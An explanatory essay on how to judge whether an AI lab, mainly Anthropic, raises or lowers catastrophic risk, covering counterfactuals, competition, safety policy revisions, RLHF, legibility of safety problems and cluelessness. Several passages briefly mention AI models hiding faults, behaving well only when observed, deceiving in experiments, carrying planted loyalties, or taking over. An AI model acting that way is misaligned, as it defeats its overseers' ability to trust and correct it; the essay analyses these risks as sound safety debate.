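# Judging an AI lab's net effect on catastrophic risk when the direction of that effect is uncertain

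## What it means to ask whether an AI lab raises or lowers risk

An AI lab is an organisation that develops advanced artificial intelligence. Many researchers, including people who run and staff the labs, think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, usually meaning human extinction or something about as bad, such as humans permanently losing control over the future. A lab can lower the risk of catastrophe, for instance by working out how to keep its systems under control, but it can also raise the risk by building a dangerous system itself or driving its rivals to build theirs faster. Most labs plausibly do both. A lab's net effect is hard to judge because informed people disagree about how large these effects are and, for several of them, whether they raise or lower the risk.

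The dispute is most developed for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company planned to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Some critics think Anthropic adds to those risks, while some employees say they joined to reduce them.

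### Net effect, channels and sign

The net effect of a lab is the change in the probability of catastrophe that the lab causes, compared with a stated alternative. The alternative is the counterfactual: a world in which nobody founded the lab, for example. In symbols,

net effect = P(catastrophe with the lab) − P(catastrophe in the counterfactual),

and the unit is the percentage point. A plus means more risk and a minus means less. This takes some getting used to, because people who argue about AI often call a lab "net positive" when they mean that it does good, and a lab that does good in this sense has a minus in front of its net effect. The direction of an effect, risk-raising or risk-reducing, is its sign.

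A channel is a causal route by which a lab changes the risk. Suppose a lab has two channels. It publishes safety methods that other labs adopt, and it competes with those labs, which makes them hurry. Suppose also that the probability of catastrophe without the lab is 10 per cent, the safety methods would lower it by 1 percentage point, and the competition would raise it by 0.6. The net effect is −1.0 + 0.6 = −0.4 percentage points, so the risk with the lab is 9.6 per cent.

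Adding up channels like this works only when they don't affect each other. If rivals skip half of the safety methods because they are in a hurry, the research lowers the risk by 0.5 points instead of 1. The total becomes −0.5 + 0.6 = +0.1, so the lab now raises risk instead of lowering it.

### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether a lab is good or bad for the world may want to know what its actual effect will be. That depends on facts nobody knows yet, such as whether rivals speed up when a new competitor appears and whether today's safety methods work on much stronger systems. Given all such facts, the net effect is a single number. Hindsight is of limited help in finding it, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the lab. A century would probably pass without a catastrophe whether the lab had cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9 or raised it from 9 to 10.

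A different thing to ask about is the lab's expected effect. The expected value of an uncertain quantity is its average over all the ways the facts could turn out, with each weighted by its probability. Suppose there is a 51 per cent chance that the lab lowers the risk by 1 point and a 49 per cent chance that it raises the risk by 2 points. Then the expected effect is

0.51 × (−1) + 0.49 × (+2) = −0.51 + 0.98 = +0.47 points.

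A lab that will probably reduce catastrophic risk can still raise it in expectation if the possible harm is larger than the possible benefit. If the harm would be twice the size of the benefit, the chance of helping must exceed two in three for the lab to reduce expected risk. If the chance of helping is 51 per cent, a harm only about 4 per cent larger than the benefit is enough to raise expected risk. Conversely, a lab with a 30 per cent chance of helping reduces expected risk if it would lower risk by 3 percentage points when it helps and raise it by 1 when it harms, since 0.30 × (−3) + 0.70 × (+1) = −0.2. Judging a lab's expected effect therefore requires estimates of how much it would help or harm, as well as how likely it is to help.

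Both calculations took the probabilities as given, but the evidence may not support a figure as precise as 51 per cent. Suppose it is equally compatible with any chance of helping between 40 and 75 per cent. With the benefit and harm as before (1 point and 2 points), the expected effect on risk is +0.80 points at 40 per cent and −0.25 points at 75 per cent. The sign of the lab's effect is then indeterminate, meaning that the evidence does not justify calling the effect risk-raising, risk-reducing or exactly zero in expectation.

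The uncertainty here is about the expected effect itself, whereas a gambler who does not know how a fair coin will land still knows what a bet on it is worth. Not knowing the sign of the expected effect also differs from knowing that the effect is zero in expectation. Suppose the lab adds a small programme that is certain to cut the risk by 0.01 points. If its expected effect had been exactly zero, the lab would now count as risk-reducing. For the lab with the range from −0.25 to +0.80, the range moves to −0.26 to +0.79, and the sign is as uncertain as before.

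### Anthropic and its founding premise

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders worked at OpenAI before starting their own firm in 2021. They wanted a company that put safety first from the beginning, and they believed that a company cannot lead on safety without building some of the most advanced models itself, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. In a 2024 interview for TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei added that a careful company that competes in the market can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety policies and governments later turn them into law. Both claims rest on the assumption that powerful AI is coming anyway. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) calls the passage to it "both turbulent and inevitable". Anthropic had about 50 people in 2022. By the time it went public in November 2026,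 it had 5,300 staff and had raised $81 billion, according to The Week's *Anthropic*.

### Compared with what?

Whether a lab raises or lowers risk depends on the counterfactual it is compared with, and changing the counterfactual alone can reverse the answer. Here are three counterfactuals for an invented lab, in a world where the probability of catastrophe with the lab as it stands is 10 per cent.

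| Counterfactual | Probability of catastrophe there | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever founded the lab | 9.5% | +0.5 points |
| The lab closes today | 10.3% | −0.3 points |
| The lab is a tenth smaller from now on | 9.9% | +0.1 points |

The entries in the table are consistent with one another. Founding the lab started a race that closing it now would not stop. Closing it would only scatter its safety team and send its customers to less careful rivals. Shrinking the lab by a tenth might keep the safety team intact and slightly reduce the pressure on other labs. A person who believes all this could therefore regret that the lab exists, oppose closing it, and hope that it grows more slowly.

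For Anthropic, the "never founded" comparison requires an account of who would have taken its place. One participant in an online discussion of the company complained that critics tend to skip this step. The participant argued that pointing out that Anthropic sped up the technology is not enough, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have held the frontier without it. TIME reports that Anthropic finished its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race, but that OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and the race began regardless. That is a fair reason to doubt that Anthropic started the race, but it is weak evidence about how the company affected the pace afterwards. By March 2024, Anthropic was selling a model that was by some measures the most capable available to the public.

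Some critics also blame Anthropic's founders for helping to build GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. That work happened before Anthropic existed, so it is part of both the world with Anthropic and the world without it, and any effect it had on risk does not count toward Anthropic's net effect. It may still be a good reason to distrust the founders.

Anthropic defends carrying on with the "closes today" comparison, or something close to it. In a critical column, *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Olson (2026) quotes the company's argument from June 2026 that slowing down could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. The argument has force if Anthropic slows down alone, but much less if all developers slow down together, which is what many of the company's critics want. The two sides can therefore agree on every fact about Anthropic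 and still give opposite answers, because one compares the world with Anthropic to a world of unrestrained rivals and the other compares it to a world with a general pause.

The effect of an individual decision also depends on what would have happened without it. An early investor in Anthropic has argued that the company would have found venture capital without his money. If he is right, his funding had almost no effect on the risk, however large the lab's own effect, which leaves only his use of the profits to judge.

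### Which outcome?

A probability of catastrophe is incomplete without a date, because a lab can raise the risk over one period and lower it over a longer one. For example, a lab that brings powerful AI forward by several years and also makes it somewhat safer might raise the probability of a catastrophe by 2035 from 6 to 7 per cent, but lower the probability of one by 2100 from 20 to 18 per cent.

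One can also judge a lab by its effect on the expected value of the future instead of the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a future with a catastrophe is worth 0 and an ordinary good future is worth 100. A lab raises the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 10.5 per cent, but it also speeds up medicine and makes the good future worth 102. The expected value is 0.90 × 100 = 90 without the lab and 0.895 × 102 = 91.3 with it, so the lab improves the future in expectation even though it raises risk. At least one contributor to the debate has defended companies like Anthropic on this ground. He argued that their work looks quite good if faster medical and economic progress matters a good deal alongside safety, and that it looks harmful mainly to people who give speed little or no value. Conversely, a lab that prevented extinction but left a handful of executives in charge of the world would score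 well on extinction risk but might score badly on the value of the future that followed.

The probability of catastrophe is the narrower measure and the easier one to argue about, because nobody has to weigh a cure for cancer against a fraction of a percentage point of extinction risk. But it leaves out things that many people reasonably care about.

### The published verdicts

People who judge Anthropic seem to be answering different questions. The harshest verdicts come from people who regard the whole AI race as indefensible. Elmore, in *Anthropic delenda est*, counts Anthropic among the "bad guys" for building superintelligence as fast as it can while paying lip service to safety, and thinks it may on some days be the worst of them. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open statement about the company's public offering, has gathered signatures under the sentence "Anthropic is not a safe AI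 company". Its signatories include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent voice for stopping the race, and Guillaume Verdon, best known for wanting AI development to go faster. They can sign the same text because it condemns the company's conduct and its use of a reputation for safety, and signing it does not require believing that the world would face a lower risk of catastrophe without Anthropic.

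Much the same applies to an exchange among insiders in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly." TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports the reply of Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher who is staying. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He conceded that the company has no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence aligned with human interests, though he believes that it "is trying its best". His estimate is for the world as it is, with Anthropic in it. He gave no figure for a world without the company, so the estimate does not show whether Anthropic raises or lowers the risk.

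Few numerical comparisons of labs exist, and the best known is informal. In an online comment exchange, one participant asked others to score AI companies by their influence on the future per dollar spent, with negative scores meaning harm (the reverse of the convention for net effect above). One respondent gave an average AI company −100 and Anthropic −75. The respondent thought that Anthropic made things worse overall by adding to the competition, but that a superintelligence under its control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone. These scores make Anthropic less harmful per dollar than an average AI company, but still harmful. However, a company that scores −75 and spends twice as much as an average one would do 50% more harm in total.

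The same writer thought there was a significant chance, though less than one half, that Anthropic would turn out to have the worst actual consequences of any company, because its attention to safety might lull people into blocking good regulation. The writer's ranking was a central guess, with a serious chance that the true order was the reverse. Another participant thought Anthropic was doing more damage than OpenAI and refused to give relative numbers because the uncertainty spanned orders of magnitude, but was sure that every number was negative. So someone can be confident about the sign of an effect while being very unsure of its size. Even the person who asked for the scores thought that scoring per dollar was unfair to small labs, because a new lab adds a competitor however little it spends. In the terms of the table above, that harm counts against founding a lab but barely matters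 when an existing lab grows or shrinks a little.

Other writers don't pick a side. The participant who complained about missing counterfactuals gave "Uncertain" as a final position on whether Anthropic has done good, without saying whether that meant even odds, an expected effect near zero, or evidence too weak to tell whether the effect is good or bad. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough. In thezvi's view, the answer depends on how hard the problem is. Anthropic looks great if its methods can solve it, but if they can't, things look grim whichever lab is ahead.

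The company's defenders tend to be more hopeful than confident. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, told readers in the September exchange that he works there because he hopes to reduce the chance of extinction-level outcomes. He also wrote, as TheWrap reports, that commercial incentives are part of why AI developers carry on despite the danger. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained why he was leaving a large philanthropic funder to help design Claude's character. He thought it plausible that Anthropic was the best place for him to help the arrival of advanced AI go well, but he was "not confident" of it and went partly to find out more. Both men are judging their own work, which means comparing the lab as it is with the same lab if someone else had their job. This doesn't settle the lab's net effect, because a lab could raise the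 risk of catastrophe overall even if many of its employees lower it.

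## Effects whose direction is disputed

An employee can ask what one job does to the risk. A verdict on a whole lab has to cover all of its channels, including those whose sign is disputed. Arguing about the total rarely shows where people part company. It is more useful to take one channel at a time and go through four steps:

1. Write out the causal chain from something the lab does to a change in the probability of catastrophe.
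2. Mark the step at which another path branches off and pushes the probability the other way.
3. Name the quantity that decides which path is stronger.
4. Say what observation would change a reasonable person's estimate of that quantity.

Protecting AI systems against sabotage could lower or raise catastrophic risk. A lab that secures its training process makes it harder for a spy, or an AI system already at work inside the company, to plant a secret loyalty in the next model. That lowers risk by making the model more likely to behave as its makers intended. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, interviewer Rob Wiblin raised a possible way that protection could increase risk. Some researchers hope that China and the United States will hold back from a military AI race because each fears that the other has tampered with its systems, and better protection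 would remove that fear. The net effect depends on how much suspicion of sabotage actually slows governments down. Karnofsky thought it quite possible that governments would go ahead anyway, each worried that the other was about to. If an army shelved a system after finding signs of tampering, that would be evidence against his view.

### Disputes about sign and disputes about size

Two people can differ fifty-fold on how much preventing model theft lowers catastrophic risk and still agree that it does. Two others might estimate that a lab's lobbying changes the risk by −0.1 and +0.1 percentage points. Their estimates are closer together, but they disagree about whether the lab should lobby more or stop.

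A dispute about whether a channel raises or lowers risk often turns out, after the second step, to be about the sizes of its two paths. Hardly anyone denies that competition makes labs hurry a little or that labs copy some of each other's safety practices, but people disagree about how large each effect is, and so about which is larger. This helps because one can look for evidence about the size of each effect separately.

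The time horizon matters too. Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether someone doing well-defined safety work today could be 60 per cent confident of helping rather than harming. Wiblin thought so, if "helping" means that people will be glad of the work in 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky was willing to accept that for modest goals, but for the very long run he put the chance only slightly above 50 per cent. His example was alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. A promising method might draw people away from a better one, make them think the problem is closer to solved than it is, or help a small group of humans use obedient AI to seize power.

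Karnofsky was more hopeful about doubling all safety work at once, since many people who are each slightly more likely to help than harm will partly cancel out each other's mistakes. This argument may not apply to a lab with thousands of staff. Their mistakes are not independent because they share a strategy, so if competing at the frontier is a bad idea, they are all contributing to the same mistake.

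### Competition at the frontier

Anthropic sells models that compete with the best from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others, which leaves those companies less time to test a model before they lose customers to a competitor. This matters even if a rival doesn't care about catastrophe, because every developer has ordinary reasons to delay a launch, such as bugs and security holes, and a close competitor makes delay more expensive. A successful new lab may also convince other companies and governments that there is a race and they should join it. Both effects raise risk. But rivals that watch a lab closely can also copy its safety practices, which could reduce risk.

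Karnofsky has made a detailed case that a lab can reduce risk by developing safety measures that its competitors copy. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and joined Anthropic in 2025. He is married to the company's president and says he is not a neutral party. In the October 2025 interview, he described a strategy of developing safety measures and then "exporting" them. Staff at a lab try an idea that might reduce risk on real products, find the many ways it fails, and fix them until the measure is practical enough for a competitor to adopt. One of his examples is Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic built to make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help. He compares the process to solar power, where heavy early spending on research eventually produced something that could compete on its own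 merits.

He also hopes that a lab's reputation for responsibility will attract talented people, which would give rivals that want to hire them a reason to behave better. A lab with popular models also learns how people use AI and how the models misbehave, and it can tell the public. This second benefit does not depend on rivals copying the lab.

Karnofsky's precedent is a campaign in which advocates funded by Open Philanthropy asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Pledges came quickly once a few companies had made them, and he thinks companies have kept about half, maybe more. The campaign worked because the change cost the companies little and did the hens some good. He suspects that AI companies are better than food companies at ignoring protesters, but that they may also need less pushing, since they already compete for staff by claiming to care about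 safety. For AI, he expects much of the work to be finding out what to ask for.

Karnofsky thinks the pressure on rivals is weak because most developers are not racing reluctantly. He believes the others would be delighted if Anthropic announced that it was slowing down. Even if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, he would expect progress to slow only slightly, mainly because fewer people would be working on it. He would welcome a slower pace in itself but thinks the overall result would be worse. A lab that wants to win will keep hurrying after a competitor leaves, but one that is afraid of being overtaken can slow down a little. Wiblin had asked whether companies with one fewer competitor might take slightly fewer risks to stay ahead. Karnofsky's answer was mostly about the lost staff, so it doesn't rule out a modest effect of that kind.

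Wiblin's main objection was that the most reckless lab may decide the outcome. The company with the best model might have the fewest safeguards, and the others' models might be too weak to stop what it builds. Would-be bioterrorists can use whichever model will help them. In a hypothetical example, five labs each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. If four of them adopt a safety measure that halves their risk, the total falls to 5.9 per cent. But if the lab that refuses the measure has an 8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the other four have 0.5 per cent each, the total starts at 9.8 per cent and the measure reduces it only to 8.9. If the lab that invented the measure also added 2 percentage points to the total risk by making everyone hurry, it would reduce risk overall in the first case and raise it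 in the second.

Karnofsky agrees with Wiblin about a world in which nobody copies the safety measures. But if most of the industry adopts them, he thinks the safer AI systems would help to catch and stop the bad ones, as police usually contain criminals despite having to follow more rules. He therefore denies that the reckless lab's 8 per cent in the example is fixed. He can't think of many cases in history where the side with 90 per cent of the resources lost to the side with 1 per cent. Wiblin says that record might mislead if biological weapons favour the attacker, if AI progress is so fast that a small lead becomes decisive, or if armies hand control to unsafe systems because they fear falling behind. He still thinks it might be easier to tell a story in which the strategy helps. Karnofsky says his picture assumes that the less responsible labs are behind, and that there is a problem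 if they aren't.

Whether a lab's influence on other developers raises or lowers risk depends on how much rivals speed up because of the lab and how much of the remaining danger comes from developers that won't copy its safety practices. The speedup is large if rivals regularly cut their safety testing short after a strong Anthropic release. Developers that won't copy the lab account for much of the remaining danger if the least careful developer is at or near the frontier.

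### The competition channel in 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules. The policy required the company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain dangerous capability, such as giving real help with making biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes the original policy as committing the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

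In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to following the stricter industry standard only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It gives the same reason for this condition as for not slowing down alone, which is that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that chief science officer Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments had not seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

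The rewrite came with a review of what the old policy had achieved. This review is some of the best evidence for the copying path. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, that some companies have since built biological-weapons filters like Anthropic's, and that the ideas behind such frameworks have informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. Although Anthropic is assessing its own policy here, the rival frameworks do exist. But some companies might have adopted the idea even if Anthropic had never existed, because Karnofsky worked on it in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and they promoted it to AI companies in general.

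The measures that spread were also fairly cheap. Anthropic says it could implement its 2025 safeguards alone at reasonable cost, but that the safeguards it once had in mind for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. For example, it cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". The record so far therefore supports Karnofsky about cheap measures but provides little evidence about whether expensive ones would spread. If the later dangers require expensive measures, spreading cheap ones will not be enough.

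The rewrite is also evidence about competitive pressure, but less direct evidence, because it shows rivals influencing Anthropic and the dispute is about Anthropic's influence on rivals. Still, if competition leads a company whose founders set out to put safety first to loosen its rules, it will probably lead less careful companies to do the same, and Anthropic is part of the competition they face. The company's reason for the change is also in some tension with the case for exporting. If the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, Wiblin's worry about the most reckless lab looks stronger. Anthropic could reply that a careful lab does some good by staying in the race and would do very little if it dropped out. That reply is consistent, but it claims less than the idea of a race to the top.

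People also disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky said that he and METR had never meant such policies as promises to pause alone, and that METR's original materials let a company carry on if its competitors did, as long as it was open about it. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic's policy had always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But a critic commenting on the same piece writes that in almost every conversation he had with Anthropic employees about the subject, they told him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the company abandoned a commitment not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

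This matters for Anthropic's influence on rivals as well as for its honour. If its framework was always open to revision, rivals that copied it copied something weaker than many outsiders thought. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July. If rivals drop their own promises to pause and cite Anthropic's example, then Anthropic has weakened their frameworks as well as its own. Its example may matter less than either side assumes if rivals keep those promises.

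The second event suggests the opposite effect. In September 2026, the news agency ANI reported that Amodei had published an essay calling for outside evaluators embedded in the labs, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed and pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

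A named rival publicly adopted a specific measure in response to Anthropic, which is close to what we would expect if Karnofsky's argument is right. This is better evidence than the frameworks of 2023, where the influence has to be inferred from the timing. But the measure is a pledge, and labs can revise their pledges, as happened in February. Its value depends on what the evaluators get to see, whether they can publish what they find, and whether a bad finding delays a launch. It is also very limited evidence about the pressure the two companies put on each other, since both can admit evaluators and keep racing. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right", but the post doesn't commit xAI to anything. In 2025 Wiblin had brought up xAI as a company that bad publicity did not seem to move, so a binding commitment from xAI would be stronger evidence against his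 objection than one from OpenAI.

### Safety research that helps to sell the product

Some safety research makes models more useful and therefore easier to sell. The revenue pays for larger models sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control them. The oldest dispute of this kind is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and the developer trains the model to produce more of what they prefer. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues described a version of it in 2017 for simulated robots and video games. Developers later used it to turn language models, which at first only continued a text, into assistants that follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests.

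Like GPT-3, RLHF is older than Anthropic, so it is not part of the company's net effect. But the same question arises for related methods that Anthropic has developed, including constitutional AI, in which a written set of principles guides much of the feedback. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that these methods have spread through the whole industry, and that some people take their success as a sign that they were commercial inventions all along. He declined to settle the matter, and said alignment is the area where people disagree most about whether anything good has happened so far.

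The popularity of RLHF doesn't show whether its net effect on risk is good or bad. A lab that wants other labs to adopt its safety methods needs methods that pay for themselves, but such methods are also likely to speed up sales. Anyone who counts the spread of RLHF as a benefit when assessing competition therefore has to count the faster progress as well.

Wei Dai (2025) summarises Christiano's defence in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. On this account, solving easy problems can help researchers solve harder ones, and they may have to learn to align today's models before they can align systems too capable for people to supervise directly. Dai questions how strong this dependence is and how promising the current approaches to the harder problem are. One of his commenters thinks RLHF makes the less obvious problems worse. That could happen if a model rewarded for answers that look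 right to people learns to hide its faults as well as to correct them. On this view, RLHF would raise risk even if it brought in no money.

Whether the lab's work reduces or increases risk depends on how much of the safety gain carries over to stronger systems, compared with how much sooner those systems arrive. If another company would have found the same method a year later, the lab is responsible only for a year's difference in safety and for whatever acceleration the head start caused. Tasks that people cannot easily check would provide evidence about how much of the safety gain carries over. Christiano's defence would gain a good deal of support if models trained on human preferences stayed honest on those tasks, and would lose support if they behaved well only when observed.

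Much safety work is unlikely to make a lab's products more attractive to customers. For example, Anthropic limits how much data can leave its network, which makes its models harder to steal but gives most customers little reason to buy more. Research on what goes on inside a model may or may not lead to better products. The total effect of a lab's safety work on its products' appeal depends on its mix of projects, so judging it by RLHF alone would be a mistake.

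### Solving the problems everyone can see

Dai's own argument would apply even to safety research with no commercial use. He calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, so that they are unlikely to release an AI system while the problem looks unsolved. Getting AI systems to refuse to help with terrorism is a legible problem for most companies. A problem is illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand, or in a common blind spot, so that leaders may well release a system without solving it. His examples in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* include the need for AI systems to be good at philosophy if people are to rely on them for safety research. Solving a legible problem removes an obstacle to release, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected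 value when judged by its effect on extinction risk.

A simple model shows how solving a real problem could raise the risk. Suppose that one visible and one hidden problem remain, and that leaders will wait only until someone has solved the visible one. Without the lab, that takes ten years, by which time researchers have a 50 per cent chance of having solved the hidden problem as well. An unsolved hidden problem leads to catastrophe 40 per cent of the time, so the risk is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. With the lab, solving the visible problem takes six years. By then researchers have a 30 per cent chance of having solved the hidden one, so the risk is 0.7 × 0.4, or 28 per cent, which is 8 percentage points higher than without the lab.

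One commenter disputed what he called the halt assumption, that leaders will hold back while a visible problem is unsolved. In July 2025 xAI's Grok model produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler", and the commenter noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company about a week later. If the leaders in the example would release the system after six years no matter what, the lab lowers the risk. Without the lab, both problems are unsolved at release, and if the visible one would independently cause a catastrophe 30 per cent of the time, the total risk is 1 − (0.7 × 0.72), or 49.6 per cent. With the lab it is 28 per cent, as before, which is 21.6 percentage points lower. On these invented numbers, the lab's work raises expected risk only if there is more than a 73 per cent chance that leaders would have waited.

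Dai answered a similar objection by limiting his claim to safety problems that really are likely to delay a release. This answers the objection, but the claim may then cover only a few problems. His premise is more plausible if a lab's leaders shelve a finished model over a flaw that everyone can see, and less plausible if they release it with the flaw still there.

Other commenters questioned the value of having time to work on hidden problems. One argued that many of the philosophical questions could wait until people have built a very capable AI, provided the AI lets them correct it. Another was suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't do plainly good work because others will respond badly to it. Dai replied that the usual argument against making AI more capable has the same form, since a more capable system does harm only if someone releases it too early or fails to secure it.

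Dai says he thought of this argument while trying to work out why he felt bad about Carlsmith's move to Anthropic, even though he had long wanted more philosophers to work on alignment. A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* says that alignment work at AI labs is almost by definition work on legible problems, with exceptions for people who can explain why their work is not.

Labs can also make hidden problems visible, which is the work Dai values most. He considers it almost as good as solving them, and it does not bring the release date forward. Anthropic may be doing this when it publishes experiments in which its models deceive people or misbehave in realistic settings. A commenter suggested that a person could join the company to make hidden problems visible to its staff, and Dai hoped Carlsmith would. But Dai warned that once a problem is visible, further work on solving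 it can become harmful if other hidden problems remain, so a safety team would have to move on just as its subject became respectable. On Dai's argument, a lab that keeps its best people on problems that already delay releases would do worse than one that moves them.

### Putting AI under fewer people's control

Labs also change risk by influencing policy. Anthropic lobbies for rules on AI, and strict rules may leave fewer organisations able to build the most powerful systems. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, described the difficulty in a November 2025 interview with Wiblin (excerpted in *Quotes*, a collection of passages on how AI safety work can backfire). Two leading developers can coordinate more easily than ten and are easier for a government to supervise, which might reduce the chance that labs race one another into losing control of AI. But if they keep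 control, a very small number of people will hold an extremely powerful technology, and Toner thinks that has historically gone very badly.

Wiblin pointed out that the choice depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophic loss of control is, which equally well-informed people put anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Suppose a policy would cut that chance by a fifth but add 1 percentage point to the chance that a small group permanently seizes power. For someone who starts from 1 in 2, the policy removes 10 points of risk and adds 1, so it is clearly worth having, while for someone who starts from 1 in 1,000, it removes only 0.02 points and adds 1. The added and removed risks are equal at a starting chance of 5 per cent.

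The calculation treats a permanent seizure of power by humans and a takeover by AI as equally bad. People who weigh the two outcomes differently could agree on every probability and still disagree about the sign of the effect. Karnofsky, for example, thinks a human dictator might be more likely than an AI to inflict suffering on purpose.

Anthropic's recent proposals could reduce the risk of an AI takeover but add to the risk of a power grab. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues for mandatory outside testing of the largest models and for a government power to block those that pose unacceptable risks. He also warns that powerful AI could allow a surprise seizure of power, including by governments, and his proposal includes limits meant to prevent this. The power to block would cover only four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research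 that speeds up the others), and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. Authorised private bodies could do the testing instead of a government agency. If these limits held, the policy would still do much to reduce takeover risk while adding less to the risk of a power grab. A government's use of the power would be better evidence of whether they held than the text of the law. For example, blocking a politically unwelcome company's model on thin evidence would suggest that they had not.

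Amodei writes that for several years safety advocates, including Anthropic, concentrated on measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports. Karnofsky doubts that such measures are neutral, because nobody knows who will be in office when a government uses those options. He thinks most policies affecting AI either concentrate control or spread it, so each has a nearly 50% chance of doing harm. Some people want to spread control deliberately. One commenter on Dai's list favours open research and openly available models, accepting that this makes other risks worse but thinking it is worth it.

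*Quotes* questions whether anyone can weigh effects like these against the benefits precisely enough to call a measure good or bad in expectation without making an arbitrary choice. That doubt is understandable for this channel because the answer depends on the chance of losing control of AI. According to Wiblin, informed people's estimates of that chance differ by a factor of 500, with the balance point of 5 per cent well inside their range.

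## Whether unforeseeable effects cancel out

An AI lab has some effects that people can name and argue about, such as competition and lobbying, and countless others that nobody can trace. For example, it might hire someone who would otherwise have moved to another city, that person might marry a colleague, and one of their great-grandchildren might start or prevent a war. If the untraceable effects are much larger than the ones people argue about, the argument may seem pointless. Philosophers have worried about this problem for more than a century because it arises for every act, not just founding a company.

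### Lenman's argument

James Lenman gave the best-known version in 2000, as an argument against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* quotes Lenman's example, set in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. A bandit called Richard raids a village and kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he spares on a whim. If Angie was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, then Hitler's millions of victims died partly because Richard spared her.

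As Shiller points out, most people of Angie's time who had any descendants in the twentieth century were also ancestors of Hitler. The number of a person's ancestral lines roughly doubles with each generation back, so over two thousand years the lines far outnumber the people who were alive.

Even a small act can change who is born. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), uses the example of helping an old lady across the road. Helping her changes where both people are for the rest of the day, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that night, and a few seconds' difference almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a consequence of helping the old lady.

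MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, a handout for an ethics course, sets out Lenman's argument against consequentialism. Acts that change who exists have massive effects that nobody can predict. Many of the most important acts do this, and a very large number of trivial acts lead to others that do. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether we are acting rightly. We could not even tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, since that also changed who exists. But we can tell that he acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false.

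Greaves thinks the worry, if sound, would trouble nearly everyone, not only consequentialists. Any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, and it is hard to weigh consequences you know nothing about.

### Whether remote effects fade away

The effects of an act might shrink with time. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared them to the ripples a stone makes on a pond. Greaves rejects the comparison because the number of people whose existence depends on an act is likely to grow from one generation to the next.

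Greaves argues that the good and bad remote effects of an act are unlikely to cancel out, even roughly. Suppose each remote effect makes the world better or worse by one unit, with equal probability and independently of the rest. The total is zero on average, but its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects. That distance is about 8 units after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000. Greaves concludes that, for any two acts, nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that either would turn out better.

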